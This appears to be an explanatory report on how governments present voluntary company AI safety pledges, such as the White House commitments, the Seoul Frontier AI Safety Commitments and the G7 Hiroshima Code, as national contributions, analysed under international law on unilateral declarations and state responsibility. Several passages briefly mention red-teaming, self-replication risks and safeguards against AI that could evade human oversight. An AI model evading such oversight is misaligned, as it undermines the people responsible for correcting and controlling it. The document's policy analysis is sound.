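# Governments presenting company AI pledges as national contributions at international summits

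## Company pledges and state commitments

Since 2023, governments have held a series of international meetings on artificial intelligence, and at several of them ministers have announced safety promises made by companies. A company pledge is a public, voluntary promise by a company about how it will develop or release AI. The pledge itself imposes no legal penalty if the company breaks it. A state commitment is a government's own undertaking about what the state will do. Governments sometimes treat a company pledge as a national contribution by presenting it to other governments as their country's share of a common effort. The term "national contribution" describes how governments use these pledges and is not a category in international law.

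Britain and South Korea co-hosted an AI summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, they announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Samsung, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai, had agreed to a set of commitments on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Under the two governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had defined. In its press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the UK government credited the host countries, saying they "have secured commitment" from the companies.

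Only the companies made commitments in the document, and they described them as voluntary. Each company should take input, as appropriate, from its home government, meaning the government of the country where it has its headquarters, when it sets its thresholds. It should also share details it cannot publish with trusted actors, including that government. For fourteen of the sixteen companies, the home government was neither of the summit's hosts (Samsung and Naver are Korean, and no signatory had its headquarters in Britain). The companies did not say to whom they were making the commitments, so it is hard to tell who could hold them to their word. Neither Britain nor South Korea committed in the document to test a model, pass a law or check anyone's compliance.

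### Four kinds of promise

Promises made around such summits differ most in what happens when they are broken. When a company breaks a pledge, usually very little happens. A national regulator may be able to punish a misleading public statement under its general law, but that penalty would exist without the summit. The only other consequence is publicity. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report on four developers that had agreed at the previous summit to open their systems to testing before release. Politico reported that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute access. When the magazine asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

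A political commitment is a government's own promise, made without intending to create a legal duty. Most summit declarations are political commitments. In November 2023, 29 governments signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England on working together towards safe AI, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's briefing *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records that the leaders of ten countries and the European Union affirmed their "common dedication" to international cooperation at Seoul. Countries went a little further the next day. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), they committed to working with companies on safeguards against AI that could evade human oversight. This is a real promise by states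 about companies, but it is only a promise to make an effort, with no way to tell when a state has done enough. A government that lets such a commitment lapse owes no reparation, though it may meet protest or find less cooperation next time.

A treaty is an agreement between states, normally in writing, that they intend international law to govern. The parties must keep it in good faith (the rule known as *pacta sunt servanda*), and a breach has legal consequences even if no court hears the case. *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, is the standard statement of those consequences. A state in breach must stop, offer assurances against repetition if circumstances require them, and make full reparation by restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation or giving satisfaction,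 such as an apology. If it refuses, an injured state may take countermeasures, which means temporarily suspending some of its own obligations towards the state in breach. Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury, and as a rule the injured state must first call on the other to comply.

A binding unilateral declaration is a public statement that one state makes alone, intending to bind itself legally. Breaking it has the same consequences as breaking a treaty, because the Commission's articles apply to any international obligation, whatever its origin. This kind of commitment deserves the most attention at AI summits, where governments make many statements but conclude hardly any treaties.

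### When a state's words bind it alone

The leading authority is a pair of cases that New Zealand and Australia brought against France in 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France did not appear in court, but its officials made statements about the tests while the cases were pending. On 8 June 1974 the French President's office announced that France would be "in a position" to move to underground explosions after that summer's series. Two days later the French embassy in Wellington wrote that the coming atmospheric tests would be the last of their type "in the normal course of events", which New Zealand read as an escape clause. On 25 July the President told a press conference that he had made it clear this round would be the last. On 11 October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975, and when someone remarked that he had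 left out the phrase about the normal course of events, he agreed.

On 1 November 1974, New Zealand's prime minister declared that nothing the French had said amounted to an assurance. The International Court of Justice (1974) found instead that France had undertaken a legal obligation to stop its atmospheric nuclear tests, and held by nine votes to six that New Zealand's claim therefore no longer had any object. The Court's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974), the companion judgment of the same day, also deals with unilateral acts that create legal obligations.

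In the New Zealand judgment, the International Court of Justice held that a public declaration legally binds the state that makes it if that state intends to be bound. No other state has to accept the declaration, give something in return or even react, and it matters little whether the declaration is spoken or written. The judges looked for France's intention in the substance of its statements and the circumstances in which they were made, and they treated the President's public statements as acts of the French state because of his office. France had always maintained that no rule of law obliged it to end its tests, but the Court held that its statements could bind it anyway. The Court also found that France had not reserved an arbitrary power to reconsider. It based this reasoning on good faith, since France had to assume that other states might take note of its statements and rely on them.

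The Court found a binding promise in remarks that the government that most wanted the promise had just dismissed as no promise at all. Taken alone, this could worry any minister who speaks in public. But under the same judgment, not every unilateral act implies an obligation, and the Court interprets a state's statements restrictively when they would limit that state's freedom of action.

The International Law Commission's *Unilateral Acts of States* (2006) condenses the case law into ten guiding principles and gives more prominence to the limits on when a declaration binds a state. A declaration creates obligations only if the state makes it "in clear and specific terms", and if the scope of those obligations is in doubt, the narrower reading applies. Context and the reactions of other states also count. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind their country by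 virtue of their office. Other representatives can do so only in areas for which the state has authorised them. They may include holders of technical portfolios, and so conceivably the technology ministers who do much of the speaking at AI summits. A state's declaration cannot create obligations for another state unless that state clearly accepts them.

A state that has bound itself by a declaration cannot withdraw it arbitrarily. Whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends on any terms in the declaration about revoking it, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have changed fundamentally. Company pledges are less restrictive. The sixteen signatories at Seoul left themselves room to change how they would meet their commitments, provided they explained the changes publicly.

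The International Law Commission's examples also tend to support caution. In two 1986 cases, between Nicaragua and the United States and over the border between Burkina Faso and Mali, the Court examined official declarations and could not infer a legal undertaking from them. In April 1995 the permanent members of the UN Security Council, all nuclear powers, made statements to the Conference on Disarmament. States without nuclear weapons doubted that the statements were binding, and the Commission remarked in a footnote that their content confirmed this doubt. It also conceded that in practice one often cannot tell whether a legal effect comes from what a state intended or from the expectations its conduct raised. Given this uncertainty, a claimant could try to argue that some summit speeches have legal effect.

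### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

A state can also be responsible for what others do, but international law does not generally attribute the conduct of private citizens and companies to the state. The International Law Commission (2007), in its commentary on the 2001 articles, explains that responsibility should cover conduct that engages the state as an organisation and should respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. Three of the exceptions to this rule could matter for AI companies.

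Under Article 5, the conduct of a company that the law has empowered to exercise governmental authority is an act of the state when the company is acting in that capacity. This covers private firms that guard prisoners, and a railway company with police powers when it is policing but not when it is selling tickets. An AI developer that tests its own product, or fails to, is not exercising governmental authority, so Article 5 does not cover that conduct. Article 5 could apply if a statute gave the developer the power to license its competitors' models.

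Under Article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a person or company is attributed to a state if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. This threshold is high. In the Nicaragua case, the United States had paid and supported the contras, a rebel force, but the International Court of Justice declined to attribute the rebels' abuses as a whole to the United States, because heavy subsidies and dependence do not amount to effective control of the operations in question. The Yugoslav war crimes tribunal later preferred a looser test of "overall control", but the Commission pointed out that the tribunal was dealing with individual criminal guilt. State ownership is not enough either. When a state-owned oil company in Iran took over property, a tribunal declined to attribute the seizure to the state without proof that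 the state had used its ownership to direct it. This matters for countries where the state owns or steers part of the AI industry. A government that presses a firm to sign a pledge does not thereby direct each of the firm's later decisions about a model.

Article 11 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility comes closest to covering what happens at summits. It applies where a state "acknowledges and adopts" private conduct as its own. The classic case is the seizure of the United States embassy in Tehran, where the militants' occupation became an act of Iran once Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities had approved it and decided to continue it. According to the Commission, general endorsement or verbal approval is not normally enough. The state must identify the conduct and clearly and unequivocally make it its own. A minister does not meet this test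 by reading out a list of signatories and calling the result historic.

This does not fully protect governments, for two reasons. First, a state can be responsible for its own omissions. Iran was already responsible for failing to protect the embassy before it adopted the occupation. If a state owes others a duty to prevent some harm, a company's pledge to be careful does not discharge that duty. Second, officials' acts in their official capacity count as the state's conduct even if they exceed their powers, though their purely private acts do not. The Commission considers even informal administrative guidance to industry attributable to the state, though this covers only the guidance itself. To establish a breach, a complainant must also identify an international obligation that the state owed, and a summit announcement seldom creates one for the testing of AI models.

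### Two sentences at a summit

Suppose a head of government tells a summit, "Our companies have agreed to test their models." The speaker has the authority to bind the state and is speaking in public, but the sentence only reports what other people have done. It describes no future conduct by the state, so there is nothing the state could have intended to bind itself to do. If one of the companies then releases an untested model, the state has broken no promise. The release is not attributable to the state either, because the company was exercising no governmental authority and nobody in government directed it to skip the test. Even a generous reading of Article 11 would not make the state responsible, because a government that adopted the promise to test would not have adopted the failure to test.

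A government that says "We will ensure that our companies test their models" is describing what it will do itself. If that statement is binding, a breach would not depend on attributing the companies' conduct to the state, because the breach would be the state's own failure to ensure the testing.

It is doubtful that the invented sentence would bind the state. France had specified which explosions it would end and when, and its President and ministers had repeated this over four months while a lawsuit about those explosions was pending. The invented sentence gives no date and does not specify which models the companies must test, how they must test them, or which companies count as "ours". A court that reads such statements restrictively would probably find only a political commitment, especially if the sentence came in the middle of a summit whose texts are explicitly voluntary. Even a court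 that found a legal duty would have to decide whether "ensure" requires the state to guarantee the result or only to do what it reasonably can, and a restrictive reading favours the weaker duty.

A government could easily make a binding commitment of its own instead of presenting company pledges. It could declare that, from a stated date, no developer in its jurisdiction will release a model above a stated size until a named public institute has tested it, and that it makes this commitment to all states as a legal obligation.

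Most real announcements resemble the statement that companies "have agreed" to something. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the Biden administration announced that it had "secured" promises from seven companies, and British officials used the same verb at Seoul ten months later. The verb describes something a government has already done. A government that uses it takes credit for the promise without saying what it will do if a company backs out. The White House fact sheet also included the government's own plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation, but officials presented these as steps to protect Americans and made no commitment to other states.

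### How governments present a pledge abroad

Governments have used company pledges internationally in three ways. First, a government obtains promises from companies at home and then works for a similar text among governments. The United States did this when it consulted twenty countries on the White House commitments and offered the commitments in support of the G7 talks that produced the Hiroshima Code, a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Second, a government hosting a summit invites companies, often from several countries, to sign a pledge and announces it as a result of the meeting, as Britain, South Korea and India have done. Third, a government or a body close to it presents abroad what the country's own companies have jointly promised. China has done this with the AIIA Commitments, which seventeen Chinese companies signed in December 2024 through the country's Artificial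 Intelligence Industry Alliance.

The same four questions apply to any such case.

1. Who promised? Names and documents matter, because pledges are easy to mix up. As TRT World reported from Seoul, sixteen companies made the frontier AI commitments on the Tuesday, and fourteen companies, Google, IBM, Samsung and Naver among them, agreed to a separate Seoul AI Business Pledge on the Wednesday.
2. To whom? A company may address its customers, its home government, a summit host or nobody in particular, and the answer decides who has standing to complain. Under a binding declaration to the whole international community, other states are entitled to require that the declaring state keep its word.
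3. What did the state itself undertake? The place to look is any sentence in which a government is the subject and the verb concerns the future. "Welcomes" and "has secured" do not count. "Will work with" counts for a little.
4. What happens on breach? The range runs from bad press, through diplomatic protest, to reparation and countermeasures. It is worth asking as well who would notice, since a promise that nobody monitors can fail without any consequence at all.

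The main meetings, from the G7 summit in Hiroshima to the leaders' meeting of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) due in Shenzhen, are these:

| Date | Place | Meeting | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–21 May 2023 | Hiroshima | G7 summit | Japan |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | AI Safety Summit | United Kingdom |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul | AI Seoul Summit | South Korea and United Kingdom |
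| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit | France, with India as co-chair |
| July 2025 | Shanghai | World AI Conference (WAIC) | China |
| February 2026 | New Delhi | AI Impact Summit | India |
| July 2026 | Shanghai | World AI Conference (WAIC) | China |
| November 2026 (planned) | Shenzhen | APEC leaders' meeting | China |

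## Turning a domestic pledge into an international text: the White House and the G7

In May 2023, President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress their responsibility for safe AI. On 21 July, Biden received those four companies at the White House together with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, and his administration announced the White House commitments. Fortune (2023) described them as safeguards that the administration had brokered, while the White House wrote that the companies had chosen to make them, so it is unclear who drafted the text. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined on 12 September. Cohere is Canadian, so the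 pledge was no longer purely American.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the eight commitments. Two are about safety. The companies would red-team their models (attack them on purpose to find out what damage they could do) and share information about risks with each other and with governments. Two are about security. The companies would protect their unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy) and reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four are about trust. The companies promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what each significant new model can and cannot do, prioritize research on societal risks such as bias, and build systems that help with problems like climate change and cancer.

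The scope clause limits the commitments that mention particular models to generative models more powerful overall than any on the market in July 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and DALL-E 2. On the day of the announcement, those commitments therefore covered none of the companies' released models. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

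The law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) reviewed the text clause by clause and found no common set of tests, no precise standard for watermarks and no rule about how often or in how much detail the companies would report. It also noted that many AI companies already red-teamed their products. It still considered the commitments the administration's most serious step so far towards regulating AI, although their wording was often broad and nobody could enforce them. Fortune noted that some of the commitments call for outside oversight without specifying who would do the auditing.

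### Twenty governments

In its July announcement, the White House wrote that it had already consulted twenty foreign governments on the commitments. The list includes all six of the other G7 countries (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) and the Netherlands. Australia, India, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea are also on it, as are Brazil, Chile and Mexico in Latin America, Kenya and Nigeria in Africa, and Israel and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East. The list does not include China or the European Union, which takes part in the G7 but is not counted as one of the seven.

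In July the White House said it had consulted twenty governments "on" the commitments, which could mean only that it briefed them on a finished text. In September it listed the same twenty but said it had consulted them "in developing" the commitments, which suggests that they helped shape the text. Neither fact sheet includes any request from those governments. The July and September summaries of the eight commitments are also nearly identical in wording, so they show no sign of any changes that foreign governments may have requested over the summer.

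The administration also tied the pledges to three projects that other governments were leading. In July it said that the United States wanted the commitments to "support and complement" Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima Process (the G7's talks on AI), Britain's plan to host a safety summit, and India's chairmanship of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum. By September it was saying that the commitments did complement all three. This is an early case of a government presenting company pledges as a national contribution, since Washington was offering other governments private firms' promises to use in their own diplomacy. On its own behalf, the administration said only that it would work with allies and partners on a strong international framework.

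In the text of the commitments, the administration mentioned a "strong international code of conduct". Three days after the announcement, the secretaries of state and commerce published an opinion article, *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly*. Akin Gump's *Secretaries Blinken and Raimondo Call for Multilateral Cooperation on Addressing AI* (2023) confirms the date. Blinken and Raimondo wrote that over the coming weeks the United States would keep working with the G7, through the Japanese-led process, "to expand and internationalise these commitments". They hoped that the G7's work could inform a code of conduct "for private actors and governments" and common regulatory principles for states.

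### From July to October 2023

The idea of an international code predated the White House commitments. G7 leaders had set up the Hiroshima Process at their May summit. On 31 May, Blinken met Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission's executive vice president, in Luleå, Sweden, at the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, a body for coordinating policy (Fox News gives the date and place). Wallace's *US, allies prep voluntary AI code of conduct, Blinken says* reports that the two were working on a voluntary code of conduct for AI and that Vestager expected a draft within weeks. So by early June, at least two international efforts could end in a voluntary code, and the White House was talking to companies at home.

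The G7's digital ministers issued a statement on 7 September. On 30 October, the day Biden signed his executive order on AI and two days before the Bletchley Park summit, the G7 leaders welcomed two finished documents, a set of guiding principles and the Hiroshima Code, in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G-7) Nations Leaders* (2023). They called on organisations developing advanced AI to commit to the Code, and told their ministers to complete a wider policy framework by the end of the year.

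The ministers endorsed that framework on 1 December. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) describe its four parts in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. The first is a background report on generative AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. The second is a set of twelve guiding principles for everyone involved with AI. The third is the Code, which turns eleven of those principles into more detailed instructions for developers. The fourth is a set of joint projects, for instance on labelling AI-generated content.

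### The two texts side by side

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contains eleven actions, while the White House text contains eight commitments. This table compares them by subject.

| Subject | White House commitments (July 2023) | Hiroshima Code (October 2023) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for major releases; attention to biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks, tool use, self-replication and bias | Internal and independent external testing at several points in a system's life; the same risks, plus nuclear weapons, threats to democracy and human rights, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city | Carried over and widened |
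| Information sharing | Set up or join a forum for shared safety standards, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework | Set up or join mechanisms for shared standards; report incidents; protect intellectual property when sharing | Carried over and widened; the American framework dropped |
| Model weights | Limit access to unreleased weights, store them securely, watch for insider threats | The same, plus algorithms, servers, data sets and physical security | Carried over and widened |
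| Flaws found by outsiders | Set up bounties, contests or prizes | Consider bounties, contests or prizes; monitor for incidents and misuse after deployment | Weaker on rewards, wider on monitoring |
| Content marking | Watermarks or provenance data for AI-generated audio and visual content | Authentication and provenance for AI-generated content generally, where technically feasible; labels that tell users they are dealing with AI | Widened, with a new qualification |
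| Public reporting | Reports on significant new public releases: capabilities, limits, safety tests, societal effects | The same, plus risks to human rights; reports kept current and clear enough for users | Carried over and widened |
| Research priorities | Bias, discrimination, privacy, protection of children | The same, plus democratic values, disinformation, intellectual property and environmental impact | Carried over and widened |
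| Socially useful AI | Climate change, cancer, cyber threats, education | Climate change, global health, education, the UN's development goals | Carried over, with different examples |
| Technical standards | Mentioned under information sharing and content marking | A separate action | Widened |
| Risk management policies | No separate commitment | Adopt and disclose policies, update them, train staff | Added |
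| Training data | No commitment | Manage data quality; protect personal data and copyright | Added |
| Systems covered | Models more powerful than any yet released, where a commitment mentions models | "The most advanced AI systems", without a firm definition | Threshold dropped |
| Duration | Until regulation on the same issues takes effect | While governments develop more lasting rules | Carried over in looser form |

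All eight White House commitments have a counterpart in the Code. The shared wording is stronger evidence of a connection than the shared subjects, since any two documents on AI safety from 2023 would probably cover testing and transparency. On cyber capabilities, both texts ask developers to consider how a system could help with "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use", and both note that such capabilities can be useful for defence. Both call for an insider threat detection programme "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". Under both, provenance data should identify the service or model that made the content but need not identify the user.

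The Code's action on testing also ends with a sentence saying that "organizations making these commitments" should advance research on interpretability and on robustness against misuse. In the White House text, the commitment on testing ends with "companies making this commitment", who promise research on the same two subjects. The phrase makes sense in a pledge, but it is odd in the Code, which is guidance that organisations may choose to endorse and which nobody had yet committed to. A drafter most likely adapted the July sentence, or one very like it, and left in the reference to commitments.

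The most important change is that the companies' promises became recommendations. Companies made the White House commitments in July. In October, the G7 governments and the EU issued a Code telling organisations what they "should" do, or in weaker passages what they "are encouraged" to do. Making the White House commitments did not amount to accepting the Code, so a company that wanted to accept it had to say so separately, as Inflection AI did in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*.

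Some of the Code's new material is stricter than anything in the July text. Under the Code, organisations should not develop or deploy advanced systems in ways that undermine democratic values, seriously harm individuals or communities, facilitate terrorism, or pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. The White House commitments contain no such list of unacceptable conduct. But the G7 dropped the one test in the July text that let an outsider work out whether a given model was covered. Habuka and Socol de la Osa think the looser definition probably reflects a wish to keep up with later advances. This is plausible, since a list headed by GPT-4 would have dated quickly. The looser definition also lets each developer judge for itself whether its systems are advanced enough to count.

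### How far the Code was an American achievement

In May 2024 the US government claimed credit for having "internationalized and expanded on" the companies' voluntary commitments through the Hiroshima Process. The claim appears in the State Department's *US International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024), a strategy for American digital diplomacy, directly after an account of the fifteen companies' pledges.

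There is good evidence for this claim. Blinken and Raimondo had announced the plan in nearly the same words three months before the G7 leaders endorsed the Code, so the claim wasn't invented afterwards. Parts of the earlier White House text also reappear in the Code. Inflection AI, which had made the July pledge, wrote on the day of the Code's release that the Code built on commitments "like those made at the White House" so that they would apply globally. Inflection wasn't neutral, since it had an interest in one set of rules for all its markets, but it knew the July text well.

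Other facts suggest a smaller American role. Japan chaired the G7 and led the process, which the State Department acknowledges in the same sentence in which it takes credit. G7 leaders had launched the talks two months before the companies made their pledges. The OECD wrote the background analysis, and the G7 describes the Code as building on the OECD's 2019 AI Principles. Habuka and Socol de la Osa find that the Code closely matches policies that G7 members already had, so any of them could easily have proposed much of its content.

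By 2023, there were already many ideas for such a code. Marc Rotenberg, an American specialist in AI policy, told Fox News that he could count some 800 codes of conduct for AI as of 2021. Common sources can explain why the two texts cover the same subjects, but they less easily explain why the texts share whole clauses, unless those clauses come from an earlier document. One obvious common source, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, was written by a US government agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. If its ideas reached the Code by a route other than the company pledges, that would still be American influence.

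The European Union's part is the hardest to judge. It took part in the G7 talks, and at the end of May Vestager had promised a draft code with the Americans. If officials did write that draft in June, both the July commitments and the October Code could be based on it. The Code would then not be derived from the White House text, and it would be wrong to say that Washington had internationalised a domestic pledge. This is only a possibility, because the news reports from Luleå show that a draft was planned but not how it was worded. The Code's passages on personal data, copyright and fundamental rights would suit the EU, but also Canada or Japan, so they don't show who drafted it.

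The shared wording therefore shows that someone took language for the Code from the White House commitments or a closely related text. It cannot show who proposed that language (it could have been an American delegate, the Japanese chair or a company), whether anyone objected, or whether the G7 would have produced a similar code without the July pledges.

"Internationalized" fairly describes the path that much of the text probably took. "Expanded" is more doubtful as a claim about the United States, because the additions on training data, risk management policies, human rights and unacceptable systems have no counterpart in the commitments, and nothing in either text indicates that American officials wrote them. The State Department credits the United States with the whole Code, including parts that the country may have accepted from others.

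### What the G7 governments undertook

The Code is addressed to organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies may endorse it, but only as developers. It contains no code of conduct for governments and no common regulatory principles for states, although Blinken and Raimondo had raised both possibilities in July. Each jurisdiction may apply the Code's actions in its own way.

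States appear in the text in a few places. They "must abide by" their obligations under international human rights law, which they already had to do. The G7 calls on organisations to follow the actions while governments develop more detailed rules, but no government promises to make such rules or gives a date for them. The G7 governments' only real undertaking is to "develop proposals", in consultation with the OECD, GPAI and others, for monitoring tools that would help organisations stay accountable. This political commitment is modest, since a government could keep it by writing a proposal that nobody adopts.

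They eventually did more than that, though it took fifteen months. According to Brookings, an American think tank, the G7 committed in the Trento Declaration of March 2024 to developing ways to monitor voluntary use of the Code. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) records that the G7's digital working group, under Italy's presidency, then asked the OECD to identify and develop suitable mechanisms. Companies tested a draft questionnaire that year. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the G7 finalised it in December, and the OECD launched it on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit.

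Meanwhile, Japan was seeking support outside the G7. On 2 May 2024, at an OECD ministerial meeting, Prime Minister Kishida Fumio announced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, made up of governments that support the process. Habuka and Socol de la Osa put its initial membership at 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members. Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia and Viet Nam joined by the end of the year, according to the Japanese ministry's record. Kenya, Nigeria and Israel had all been on the White House's list of twenty. The group first met in person in February 2025 and set up an accompanying Partners' Community.

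Four days after Kishida's announcement, the State Department published its strategy, which promised to work for wider acceptance of the Code by countries and companies beyond the G7. In the same week, two governments were presenting the Code abroad in compatible roles, Japan as the host of the process and the United States as the source of the content. Japan has continued in its role. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) shows that Japan's ministry and the OECD co-hosted a session on the reporting framework in New Delhi in February 2026, the month of India's AI summit.

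### Who reports to the OECD, and who checks

The reporting framework is a public questionnaire. An organisation describes how it applies the Code, and the OECD puts the answers online under the organisation's name. The questions fall under seven themes, which the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* lists:

- risk identification and evaluation
- risk management and information security
- transparency reporting
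- organisational governance and incident management
- content authentication and provenance
- research and investment
- advancing human and global interests

Together they cover all eleven actions of the Code. Organisations can submit a report at any time, and the OECD invites them to update it every year.

Thirteen companies had promised to take part when the framework opened, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). Six were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) and seven were Japanese. All thirteen reported in 2025, although Amazon's report appeared at the end of October, more than six months after the April deadline for the first round. Brookings' *HAIP Report Annex* (2026) confirms that Google reported. The year's total was 25 reports, which *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses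 locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, from the French business publication Alliancy, called a modest result for a G7-backed project.

The OECD then revised the questionnaire and launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers under the French presidency. Model developers, application developers and organisations that only use AI now answer different questions, and many of the written answers come with tick-boxes so that readers can compare them. New questions cover AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The OECD (2026) announced that more than fifty organisations had already pledged to report under the new version.

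By 30 November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 from the first year and 35 from 2026. They came from about 44 organisations, many of which reported in both years. About twenty of the organisations that had pledged in May were among the 2026 reporters. Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral AI had also pledged but were not yet among them. They may still report, since the OECD will include reports received by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis.

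The G7 wrote the Code for the developers of the most advanced systems, but the 2026 reporters include the Paris public transport operator RATP, a school in South Korea and a number of small consultancies, so a rising total does not mean that the framework covers more of frontier AI. Fifteen companies made the White House commitments, which included a promise to publish information about their models. Seven of them have reported under the Code at least once: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The list has no report under the name of Meta, Nvidia, IBM or any of the other five, although one American entry from 2026 is unnamed and may well be Google's.

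Japanese organisations submitted nine of the 25 reports in 2025; Japan had started the process. French organisations submitted none that year and ten in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and hosted the relaunch. Italy and Britain, both G7 members, had none in either year. The numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, but the pattern suggests that companies report when their own government takes an interest. No Chinese organisations are on the list.

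The OECD does not check whether the reports are true. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the secretariat said it would confirm that an organisation was based in an eligible jurisdiction, had answered every question and had supplied working links, but would not assess the substance of the report. The OECD attaches a similar disclaimer to the published reports and makes the organisations solely responsible for their accuracy. Organisations that commit to the Code and complete a report may appear under a "HAIP Brand" (for Hiroshima AI Process), with their names and logos on the OECD's website. The OECD says this neither endorses an organisation's practices nor certifies that it complies with the Code, but a customer who sees the logo could easily miss that distinction.

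The reports still have some use, because when competitors fill in the same form, their answers can reveal what they do not do. Of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September 2026, 26 build or use AI agents. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* finds that 20 of those 26 describe specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight describe risk assessments that look beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems it can reach. A regulator or a large customer could raise such a gap with the companies concerned. But the figures depend entirely on what the organisations chose to write, so one that overstated its safeguards would look better than one that was candid.

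The framework has also outlasted the American administration that claimed the Code as its own work. Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, after the G7 had settled the questionnaire and eighteen days before the OECD launched it. The Biden administration's plan to win wider acceptance for the Code was a policy statement that did not bind its successor. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce have reported in both years since then, but on their own behalf, so their reports do not show whether the present administration supports the Code, ignores it or would still present it to other governments as an American contribution.

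## Gathering signatures as host: Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi

The White House gathered promises mostly from American companies and took them to the G7. A summit host does not need a large AI industry of its own, because it can invite companies from several countries to sign a common text and then present the list of signatories as an outcome of the meeting. The host may regulate what those companies sell in its market, but most of them develop their models elsewhere, under another government's laws. The host contributes by sending the invitations, setting a deadline and announcing the names.

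### Bletchley Park, November 2023

In September 2023, before Britain asked for signatures, its Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists nine areas that the request covered, including responsible capability scaling, a framework for managing risk as a company makes its models more powerful. The companies published their answers on 27 October, five days before the Bletchley summit. According to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the government published its own paper on good safety practice the same day to inform the talks.

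Outsiders could therefore compare the answers with the government's advice. In the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies*, fifteen academics, regulation experts and technical researchers counted 42 recommended practices and scored six companies against them. No company met more than 82 per cent of the practices, and several met far fewer. In a statement on the UK Parliament website, the government listed seven companies that responded (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), so one answer may have arrived too late for scoring. The government also said the policies set out each company's own position and opened it to public scrutiny.

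The companies had not agreed on anything with one another. Each described its own practices in a separate document and could revise them later without breaking a common promise. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as the summit opened, makes a different objection, that company policies cannot address some of the most important priorities. According to a summary beneath the essay, governments needed a plan immediately in case nobody could deal with the risks before the technology became widely available.

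At the summit, countries and companies agreed that states should test new models before companies deploy them, partly through AI safety institutes, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the British government as saying that its institute would not designate any system as "safe" or take responsibility for decisions to release one. The government hoped the tests would give early warning of the worst risks, but companies would still decide whether to release the models the institute tested.

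Britain also made a promise of its own when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced on 26 October that it would set up the AI Safety Institute. The government could found and fund the institute without anyone else's consent. But to test models before release, the institute needed companies to give it access, and most of those that had agreed to do so were slow to provide it.

### What the Seoul Commitments ask of a company

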